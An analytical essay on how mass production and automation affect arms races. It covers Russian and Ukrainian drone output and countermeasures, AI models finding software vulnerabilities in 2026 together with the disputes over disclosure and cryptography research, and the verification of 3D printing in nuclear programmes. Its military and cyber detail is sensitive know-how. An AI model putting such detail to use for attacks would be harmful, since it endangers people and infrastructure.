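The early figures for Ukrainian production are rough. The research group StateWatch counted 1,200 drones for 2022 and 1.7 million for 2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine, but left out orders from charities, army units and city councils. Kabachynskyi, in *Ukraine Now Set to Produce 4 Million Drones Annually*, cites a Kyiv School of Economics study that found 3,000 to 5,000 in 2022 and 300,000 in 2023. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000 for 2023, 2.2 million for 2024 and at least 4 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is the firmest, since the defence ministry and independent analysts both put it at about 4 million.

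Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 range from 5 to 10 million. Analysts cited in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* expect 5 or 6 million. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Zelensky claimed in July that Ukraine was making 10 million a year. Other evidence suggests a number in between. The Belarusian news site Хартия'97, in *Украина резко нарастила производство FPV-дронов* (2026), quotes a soldier and former member of parliament who puts the year's FPV output at 8 to 9 million. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the state procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, which is a rise of almost 270 percent, not 370. According to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million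 FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025), the agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones that year, so the same growth over a full year would give about 9 million. Ukrainian officials have reason to report high numbers, though, and the agency may have taken over purchases that others used to make, so about 8 million seems a fair guess.

Most figures for Russian drone production come from Vladimir Putin or Ukraine. Swissinfo quotes Putin as saying that the armed forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023, and www1.ru's *Russian military received 1.5 million UAVs and 180 combat aircraft and helicopters* (2025) gives his figure for 2024 as more than 1.5 million. Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* summarises a Bloomberg report on Russian official statistics, which show that drone production rose 68 percent in 2025 and was 117 percent higher in April 2026 than a year before.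 If these rates apply to Putin's figure, and April was typical, Russia made about 2.5 million drones in 2025 and will make about 5.5 million in 2026. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones alone in 2026.

Daily drone use provides a partial check on claims about output. Katola (2026) reports in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* that Russia used 8,836 attack drones on one day in early December and more than 10,000 on one day in October. At 8,836 a day, it would use 3.2 million a year. An annual output of several million is therefore believable, but 7.3 million would mean making 20,000 a day.

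If output grows by a factor of r from one year to the next, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r months. For example, Ukraine's output rose from 2.2 million drones to 4 million in 2025, a factor of 1.82, which gives a doubling time of about 14 months.

| Year | Ukraine's output | Doubling time | Russia's output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 to 5,000 | | No reliable figure | |
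| 2023 | 300,000 to 800,000 | 1 to 2 months | 140,000 | |
| 2024 | 1.7 to 2.2 million | 4 to 11 months | 1.5 million | 3½ months |
| 2025 | 4 million | 10 to 14 months | 2.5 million | 16 months |
| 2026 | About 8 million | 12 months | 5.5 to 7.3 million | 8 to 11 months |

These doubling times are for a product, so they are little evidence of how fast factories can build factories. Drone makers hired workers, rented workshops and bought parts that other industries already made in bulk, much as American car makers turned to tanks in 1942. In Binder's model of converting an economy, small industries likewise double within months, while large ones take years. Drone output now doubles about as often as Binder thinks a fully automated economy would, but this is probably a coincidence.

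Production of long-range drones has grown at a similar pace. Russia could make up to 2,700 Shahed-type attack drones a month in September 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). Thirteen months later, the figures Ukrainian military intelligence gave NV for *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* added up to about 6,000 a month, which implies a doubling time of 11 months. Decoys and reconnaissance drones bring the total to about 10,000 a month. In January 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief warned that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day, as Литвин (2026) reports in *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*. By October, total production had reached about a third of that rate, which is a reason to discount the other plans too.

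### Redesigning the Geran

Iran delivered the first Shahed drones to Russia in August 2022, and that autumn the two countries agreed on a $1.75 billion deal to build them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. A second Russian factory, in Izhevsk, began making its own version in 2023. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces how engineers at the two plants changed the drone.

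The Geran navigates partly by satellite, so Ukraine jams the signals. Russia's main countermeasure is an antenna with several elements. The number of directions from which it can cancel interference is one less than the number of elements, so the four-element antenna that the Geran carried in mid-2023 could handle three. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May, which a Russian technical report apparently attributed to a flaw in the antenna. Russia had introduced a circular antenna with eight elements by January 2025, a sixteen-element antenna by March, and a version with the sixteen elements rearranged by June.

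Other changes began as improvisations. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its fin. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was meant to report the drone's position until it was shot down, so that later drones could avoid the spot. By early 2025 Alabuga was fitting a standard version with a Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobbyist computer), two Chinese modems, and SIM cards from both countries. By the end of that year the unit had moved inside the drone's body. A Starlink satellite terminal, first seen in September 2024, never became standard. Chinese radios that relay one another's signals spread faster, appearing in the summer of 2025 and reaching every series of Geran by early 2026. These radios let an operator watch live video and steer the drone to a new target.

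New parts reach the front quickly. On 15 October 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran drone whose satellite receiver had been installed on 8 October, so the drone had left the factory at most a week earlier.

Much of the change in FPV drones is in software. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes how Ukrainian developers adapted free hobbyist programs so that pilots can see when the enemy is jamming the link and change frequency. Once a program works for one unit, others can copy it at almost no cost, which is the increasing return that Brito and Intriligator thought Richardson's model left out. Manufacturers also hear directly from users. Ukrainian brigades order from an online marketplace, and pilots earn points for the targets they hit.

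The Strategist reports that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months before replacement in 2022, but only four to six weeks by early 2025. These figures fit parts and programs better than whole weapons. Russia first used Iranian-built jet-powered Shaheds in January 2024, because jets can outrun interceptors. But the original body was too weak for the higher speed, so engineers had to design new ones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and change the production lines. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* puts the time from experiment to 3,000 a month at about two and a half years. This is quick for a new aircraft, but much slower than the overnight change that Treder expected from molecular factories.

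### Where people are still needed

People did this design work, possibly including students at Alabuga's technical college, and people also do much of the assembly. According to NV, Russia has greatly enlarged the automated assembly lines at Alabuga and the plants that mould the drones' bodies. But *Russian Defense Ministry Publishes Rare Footage of Tatarstan Drone Factory Employing Teens* (The Moscow Times, 2025) describes footage from a Russian military television channel that showed lines staffed largely by ninth-graders and trainees. The channel spoke of "hundreds of machines and thousands of workers".

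CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Yelabuga is the nearby town) uses satellite pictures to show that the site grew from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116, with housing for about 20,000 workers. It also repeats reports that the factory makes more than 5,500 drones a month and that North Korea is supplying 12,000 workers. If 20,000 people did nothing but make those drones, each drone would take about three and a half months of one person's labour. The real figure is probably much lower, because some of the housing may be empty and residents may have other jobs. Still, a factory that needs this much housing is far from fully automated.

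Two large buildings next to the main factory took about six months to build in 2024. Construction of another began in August 2022. It looked finished by April 2023 and started operating a year later. These delays are in the range that Binder allowed for.

Ukraine has more than 160 makers of FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), and many other people assemble drones at home. Because production is so dispersed, Russia can't destroy it with a few missiles. But having so many producers also creates disorder. Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 models, according to *Game of drones* (2025), from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw.

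Both countries also depend on China for parts, so neither drone industry is close to closure in the NASA lunar study's sense. Ukraine's makers buy Chinese motors, batteries, circuits and cameras. Some drones unwind optical fibre behind them to escape jamming, and about 90 percent of the optical fibre on the market is Chinese. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Carbon fibre is another bottleneck. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych 2026) describes leaked documents suggesting that one planned plant could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 percent, but not until 2029.

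Ukraine depends on foreign services too. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite link, disrupted the crews who hunt Geran drones. After three days, every mission that used the link had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

Flying the drones takes labour as well, because nearly every FPV drone needs a pilot. Software that recognises the target can take over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is worst. OSW judged in 2025 that the software wasn't yet reliable enough for wide use. In December 2026, Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv, and Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) for that week says some Russian designs can find, choose and hit a target with no operator. If such drones work at the front, they may save more labour than any improvement in the factories.

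### What it costs to stop a Geran

Jervis's question about the price of defence has a fairly clear answer here, but the answer changed during the war.

No one outside Russia knows exactly what a Geran costs, but CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* cites estimates from $20,000 to $80,000. If the propeller version costs $35,000, Ukraine would have to spend $114 to offset each dollar of attack with Patriot missiles, which cost about $4 million each. It would run out of missiles long before Russia ran out of drones. Ukraine's alternative is a small, fast drone that rams the Geran or explodes beside it. Razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”* quotes an interview in which Zelensky says that each interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000 and that stopping one Shahed costs about $10,000, which implies two or three interceptors per target.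 On these figures, Ukraine spends 29 cents to offset each dollar of attack.

Russia can worsen that ratio with decoys made of foam and plywood, which form about a third of its mass attacks, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Suppose a decoy costs $5,000 and Ukraine has to spend $10,000 to stop it, the same as for a real drone. The average attacking drone, including decoys, then costs $25,000, and Ukraine still spends only 40 cents on defence for every dollar Russia spends on the attack.

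But some drones get through. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones in night raids in November 2026 and that Ukraine brought down about 82 percent of them. If Ukraine spends $10,000 on each attacking drone and nearly 18 percent get through, the attack costs Ukraine more than it costs Russia once the average drone that gets through does about $85,000 of damage. A large power transformer can cost millions. The attacker can therefore have good reason to continue even when stopping a drone costs less than launching one.

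Price also matters less than having enough interceptors in the right place. Euronews (2026) reported that Ukrainian units were receiving more than 1,500 interceptors a day in January. At two or three per target, that is enough to stop 500 or more drones a day, while Russia launched an average of 214 a day in November. But many of those interceptors are too slow to catch jet-powered drones. According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), interceptors gained the advantage in the spring and Russia launched fewer drones. Russia then sent about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall. By November, jets made up about 44 percent of the drones in the night raids.

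An interceptor that was cost-effective in May could be useless against much of what arrived in August. When weapons become obsolete this quickly, stockpiling them before a war makes little sense. Governments would do better to maintain the capacity to produce whatever a war turns out to require. This makes latent production capacity more important and the size of existing arsenals a poorer guide to military strength.

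### What mass production did to the front line

Drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the most dangerous part of the front, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Ukraine set out to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, where drones would find and hit anything that moved, according to OSW. Both armies have pulled their tanks and artillery back several kilometres. Хартия'97 reports that Russian assault groups, which had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war, now often have two to four.

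OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV drone strikes fail to destroy their target because of armour and jamming. It also estimates that jamming may have stopped as many as three-quarters of both sides' drones in 2024. A brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month, but in 2025 a typical Ukrainian brigade used only several hundred a month. Just Security gives a price of $300 to $400 per drone, so even using ten to destroy one vehicle is a good exchange.

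Drones have mostly favoured the defender on the ground, because soldiers crossing a field are easier to see than soldiers in a cellar. Ukrainian officers told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that used to need dozens of men in trenches. Mines, fortifications and artillery also slow attacks, so drones are not the only reason for the slow pace of the war.

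Drones have also helped attackers. Russian units with fibre-guided drones, which jamming can't affect, helped to push Ukraine out of Russia's Kursk region in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* argues that drone strikes on roads and supplies behind the front probably helped Russia to advance in several other places. In the spring of 2026, Ukraine used drones in a similar way against Russian command posts and supply lines and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, reversed Russia's momentum. Attackers still have to cross open ground, however, and neither side's gains have been decisive.

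The attacker has the advantage far from the front, because there are more refineries and power stations than anyone can guard. Russia's defence ministry says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026. That number is probably inflated, but both countries are clearly bombing each other's industry on a scale they could not have afforded with cruise missiles.

### The United States and China

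The United States makes far fewer drones than Ukraine. Euromaidan Press cites a Bloomberg figure of 100,000 American combat drones a year, which Ukraine now makes in less than five days. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, mainly with China in mind. It had reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. A later programme, Drone Dominance, set out to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones over about two years, at a starting price of roughly $5,000 each. Ukraine makes that many drones in two weeks. The starting price is more than ten times that of a basic FPV drone, partly because the Pentagon won't buy drones with critical Chinese parts.

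The United States has also copied the Shahed. CSIS argues that the United States still couldn't match Russia's pace of redesign, because American rules treat a weapon in service as a finished product. Each change needs a formal proposal, ordinary commercial parts count as a risk, and one main contractor usually builds each type. CSIS concedes that most of these rules exist for defensible reasons. A country at peace has less need to accept drones that may not work. The latest reform is an Autonomous Warfare Command that would unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. It is meant to begin operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported by DefenseScoop.

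China's exports are the main evidence of its strength in drone production. By OSW's count, Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light Chinese drones in 2024, six times the annual American output of combat drones, while Chinese firms supplied parts to both armies. China has displayed its own copy of the Shahed, but its stockpile of attack drones matters less than how quickly its consumer industry could switch to making them. Ukraine's output doubled every month or two when it was starting from almost nothing and had to import its parts. China would start with motor, battery and camera factories already running, and could stop exporting to its opponents. OSW thinks a general Chinese embargo is unlikely because many parts reach Ukraine through third countries, but the situation would be different if China were fighting in the war.

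### Whether this is an arms race

Russia and Ukraine certainly respond to each other's weapons. Jamming led to better antennas and fibre-optic control, Geran attack drones led to interceptors, and interceptors led to jet-powered drones. The growth in production is weaker evidence of an arms race, because two countries at war would both arm heavily even if neither watched the other's drone output. Smith gave a similar warning about defence budgets, which may rise together because of a common cause.

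Arms-race stability, as defined here, depends on whether a side gains an advantage by surging ahead. In this war, such advantages have lasted a few months at a time. CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine II* reports that participants at a defence conference said Ukraine's technical leads are often short-lived because Russia can identify and copy them. The race is therefore moderately unstable. Each side has a strong reason to get the next improvement first and good reason to fear falling behind, but so far neither has been able to turn a lead into victory.

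Money still limits drone production in both countries. Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, an average of more than €3,000 each once the larger types are included, and a Ukrainian deputy minister told NATO lawmakers that the country could make 20 million a year if its allies paid for them. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to documents that Ukraine says it obtained (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Richardson's coefficients a and b, which represent the burden of arms, have not fallen to zero, and cheap drones have mainly given both countries more firepower for the same burden.

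The United States and China are rivals and do a good deal of planning, but they are hardly racing to build up drone numbers yet. American drone purchases have fallen far short of their targets, and China can wait because it already has the factories.

Gubrud was right that electronics and software could bring a very large build-up without assemblers, but not about its speed. Output has doubled about once a year, so a month's delay matters little, and Ukraine and Russia have had time to notice and copy each other's changes. Gubrud also expected production to escape the limits of human labour, whereas Russia recruits teenagers and looks abroad for workers. The war has shown how much states can produce with cheap parts and ordinary labour, but it doesn't test what would happen if production no longer needed workers.

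A lead in numbers has also mattered less than Gubrud supposed. In 2024 Ukraine made about 1.5 times as many drones as Russia. Under Lanchester's square law, that would have given it about twice Russia's fighting strength in a battle of drones alone. But the square law applies to units that can survive to shoot again, and an FPV drone destroys itself on its first target, so the advantage is closer to 1.5 to 1. Russia also had more artillery and more men.

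The strongest support for Gubrud's fears about striking first came in mid-2025. In an operation called Spider Web, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries, parked them near air bases, and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Gubrud had imagined insect-sized devices carrying out this kind of sabotage, and Ukraine carried out a cruder version with quadcopters. Russia's missile submarines and silos were untouched, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. But bombers in the open are now vulnerable to an attack launched from a lorry for a few hundred thousand dollars, as they were to missiles around 1960. A government that relies on them would have some reason to use them early in a crisis, though it could instead protect them by building hangars.

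## Automated discovery of software vulnerabilities

Unlike a new drone design, a software attack doesn't have to go through a factory before it can do harm. Once a program that breaks into a computer works, its owner can copy it in seconds and use it against every machine with the same flaw. Nearly all the cost is in the design, an extreme case of the increasing returns that Brito and Intriligator described. The size of a cyber arsenal therefore depends very little on the doubling time of factories and mainly on how quickly its owner can find flaws. In 2026, AI models began finding them in very large numbers.

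### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files or take control of the machine. A researcher who finds one usually reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the program, and gives them a deadline, traditionally 90 days, before publishing the details. The maintainers check the report, write a repair and test that it breaks nothing else. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the repair. A phone may install it overnight, but a hospital may wait months because it can't switch its equipment off, and some old devices never get the repair.

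Attackers have less to do than defenders. They must find a flaw and work out how to exploit it, but one flaw is often enough, and an attack that fails on most machines may still be worthwhile. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because it reveals that a flaw existed and roughly where, before many users have installed the patch. AI can help both sides find flaws faster and help maintainers write patches, but it does much less to speed up installation.

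Delay matters more when many people are searching for flaws. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) studied more than 200 secret attack programs and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is 1.4 percent. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, the chance would be 16 percent over 90 days and 5.5 percent over 30. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, so volunteers will have to work faster.

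### What the 2026 counts measure

The public catalogue of known flaws gives each one a CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 a day later, and 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of the published flaws are years old, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become worse. Part of the rise also comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers, as the tracking site Zero Day Clock explains.

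VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, a share that has stayed steady. If that share held while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37 percent while published flaws rose by 105 percent. Google found that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Zero Day Clock never divides exploited flaws by published ones, largely because CVE numbers are now issued more widely, which raised only the published count. None of these figures measures damage, because attackers can use a single flaw against thousands of organisations.

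Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October, only one of which attackers were known to be using already, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. Before June it had averaged about 100 a month. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, notes that the previous record for an entire year was 1,261 and that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. A rich company can evidently repair flaws about as fast as AI finds them, but its customers must then install over a thousand repairs.

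Volunteers have fared worse. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability, to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) sets out Anthropic's figures for 2 November, which cover several stages.

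| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reports that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Reports that the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts the first number with the last, and adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. The comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix unreported vulnerabilities. A fairer ratio is 217 out of 5,087, or about 4 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) puts the number of confirmed repairs at 629 by the end of November, which raises the ratio to 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the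 figures also leave out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. But VulnCheck is right that checking reports takes maintainers' time. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but gave no number (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attacks can therefore increase even if attackers find no more secret flaws, because organisations that install patches late or never leave many known flaws open.

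### Limits on who can use the strongest models

Glasswing restricts access to Mythos, which Anthropic did not offer to the public when it introduced the model. By June the programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). It is meant to let defenders search for flaws first. If attackers get an equally capable model six months later, the most important flaws may already be fixed.

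The US government has imposed limits too. In June it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a release. The government also placed a temporary export control on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Export controls can keep foreign customers from using an American model, but they can't stop foreign companies from training their own.

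VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew. According to the article, the administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models.

Restricting the release of a model helps defenders only if the right ones get access and have time to act on what they find. A volunteer project or a small country's power company may get neither. Foreign governments also have reason to worry about who has access. A search for flaws looks the same whether the searcher plans to repair them or save them for an attack, and an agency like the NSA has reasons to do both. Jervis's security dilemma therefore applies to model access, even if every current user is repairing software.

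### The dispute over cryptography research

Most flaws are in particular programs. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is more serious, because it affects every product that uses the method, and replacing the method everywhere takes years. It can also expose old secrets, since a government may have recorded encrypted messages hoping to read them later.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government. They have not said which methods are affected. Outsiders don't know whether the discoveries weaken the mathematical assumptions behind these methods or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These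 findings are separate from papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises this story and a report that OpenAI's research chief had already told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI on problems that could break encryption. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, partly because it feared China might steal the work. The NSA disputes the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

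In a joint statement of 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published, the companies announced no pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because no one can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country. (Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

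Both sides want to keep dangerous findings secret for now, but they disagree about whether to look for more. The answer depends on whether a rival is more likely to make the discovery independently or to steal it. If the rival would probably make the discovery anyway in the years it takes to replace the old encryption, a pause only leaves defenders less prepared. If the rival is years behind but good at espionage, the research might give it a weapon it would otherwise lack. Faster replacement helps in both cases, and both companies plan to replace the encryption in their own systems by mid-2027.

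### Whether more searching favours attack or defence

If AI made both attackers and defenders ten times better at finding flaws, one side could still gain an advantage, according to *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). In its models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, equal growth in investment on both sides favours attack when investment is low and defence when it is high. In a ground invasion, a defending army too small to cover its frontier leaves gaps, and larger forces on both sides at first help the invader exploit them. Once the defender has enough troops for the whole frontier, the gaps close.

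A small example shows how this could work with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker then has a usable flaw with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

The last column of the table assumes that each repair has a 5 percent chance of never reaching the target's machine.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw, all repairs installed | Attacker has a usable flaw, 5% of repairs missing |
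|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 95% |
| 90% | 61% | 75% |
| 99% | 9% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 41% |

When attacker and defender both find few flaws, the attacker probably has none to exploit. As both improve, they find different flaws, and the attacker's chances rise. When both find nearly every flaw, the defender has repaired almost all of those the attacker knows. But if a few repairs never reach the target, most of the defender's gain disappears, which fits the NCSC's finding that attackers succeed with old weaknesses.

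Automated discovery may favour defenders because owners can search their own code before they release it, and Glasswing gives some of them better tools than most attackers have. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving attackers with fewer that only they know about. Hinton reports that Cisco's Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Poireault (2026) writes in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher judged in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

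Automated discovery may favor attackers because programmers keep writing new code, attackers can choose the worst-defended target, and much of the world's software belongs to people who can't repair it quickly. The 2026 counts suggest that defenders have found only some of the vulnerabilities in most software. If they had found nearly all of them, the monthly totals would be falling despite continued searching, but Microsoft's was still rising in October. The most likely result is a few dangerous years, after which large technology companies are much safer than they were in 2025 and neglected systems are in more danger. A country's security may depend more on how quickly its hospitals and power stations install updates than on how good its best AI model is.

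### Secret stocks and early use

A government that keeps a software flaw secret for later use can no longer exploit it once someone else finds and repairs it. *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) works out when to use such a flaw, given that using it now may reveal it and waiting risks losing it unused.

Take a flaw that works only once. Each year brings one opportunity to use it, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and k is the chance that the flaw survives another year. The owner should use it whenever the opportunity is worth more than

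(1 − √(1 − k²)) ÷ k

At the 5.7 percent yearly loss that Ablon and Bogart estimated, k is 0.943 and the threshold is 0.71, so the owner waits for something important. If AI raises the yearly loss to 50 percent, the threshold falls to 0.27. Governments that know of secret software flaws would then have reason to use them in minor disputes, or for ordinary spying, because they could no longer count on still having them in a war.

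This resembles the pressure that Gubrud forecasts on a weaker power to use an advantage before losing it, but it is less dangerous in one respect. Unlike a missile strike, which can destroy the other side's missiles, a cyberattack normally leaves the victim's own attack programs intact, so striking first doesn't prevent a reply. Attacks on nuclear command systems are more serious. An exception arises when both sides know of the same flaw, because whoever uses it first is likely to prompt a repair that makes it useless to the other. Similar AI models would make such overlaps more common. Cyberattacks could also encourage a surprise attack by conventional forces, if a general expected to disable the enemy's radar for a few hours and knew that the method would work only once.

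Repairing software, unlike most physical defences, also protects rivals. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects Chinese and Russian users as well as American ones, and it removes a possible weapon from every arsenal that contained it. Governments that wanted to calm an arms race could therefore agree to report more of the flaws they find, although none could prove that it had reported them all.

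### Comparison with virtual arsenals

Secret software flaws are the closest existing equivalent to Gubrud's "virtual" arsenals of untested designs. They are just as hard to see from outside, and an attack may fail because the target recently changed its software. Showing a flaw to a rival as a deterrent would also let the rival repair it.

Even a complete list of the software flaws a country keeps secret would soon be out of date, since a government with a good model and a large data centre could find more. Inspectors would find this latent capacity especially hard to measure, because the same computers can repair software, train models or answer customers' questions. Counting chips would set an upper limit on this capacity, but a better model can find more flaws with the same chips, and a spy can steal a model by copying files.

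A state would still have to build the weapons in Gubrud's virtual arsenals, and a rival might notice. A software attack may give no such warning. But software can't occupy territory, and the victims of an attack can often restore their systems within days or weeks. Software arsenals are also much more perishable than the ones Gubrud feared. Microsoft's October update may well have disabled weapons that several governments had kept for years, without Microsoft or those governments' rivals ever knowing.

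## 3D printing and the verification of production capacity

An inspector can't easily tell what a factory that can make almost anything will be used for, just as they can't easily tell whether a data centre is repairing software or looking for ways to attack it. An ordinary factory may need months of retooling before it can switch to weapons, but one that works directly from computer files might need only new files and different raw material. Metal 3D printers come closer to this flexibility than most machines. Governments have worried about them mainly because they might help a country build nuclear weapons.

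### What a printer could add to a nuclear programme

A typical metal printer spreads a thin layer of powder, melts part of it with a laser, and repeats this until the layers form a solid object. Engineers call this additive manufacturing because it adds material, whereas older machine tools cut it away. A printer can make shapes that cutting tools can't, and it needs no moulds, so it suits complicated parts in small numbers. The build file that controls it contains both the design and the machine's instructions, so it includes some of the knowledge that a skilled machinist used to supply.

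Nuclear companies want 3D printers for ordinary reasons. They often need only a few copies of a reactor part, and a foundry may take a long time to set up for such a small order. Laboratories and companies in the United States and China have worked on printing reactor fuel and large pressure vessels, and American weapons laboratories are also adopting the technology.

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, and a 3D printer can't produce either. At most, it could make some parts for the plants that produce them. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, judged that printing the core of a weapon was clearly not possible at the time. Large parts are also hard to print, printing is slow, and people must prepare each job and finish the product.

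### Telling civilian work from military work

A 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* by a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School uses the security dilemma to work out when 3D printers would make nuclear rivalries worse. Printers would make no difference if they didn't make a bomb easier to build. The article treats this as a serious possibility, since older tools can already make many of the same parts, and the spread of automated machine tools had little visible effect on relations between states.

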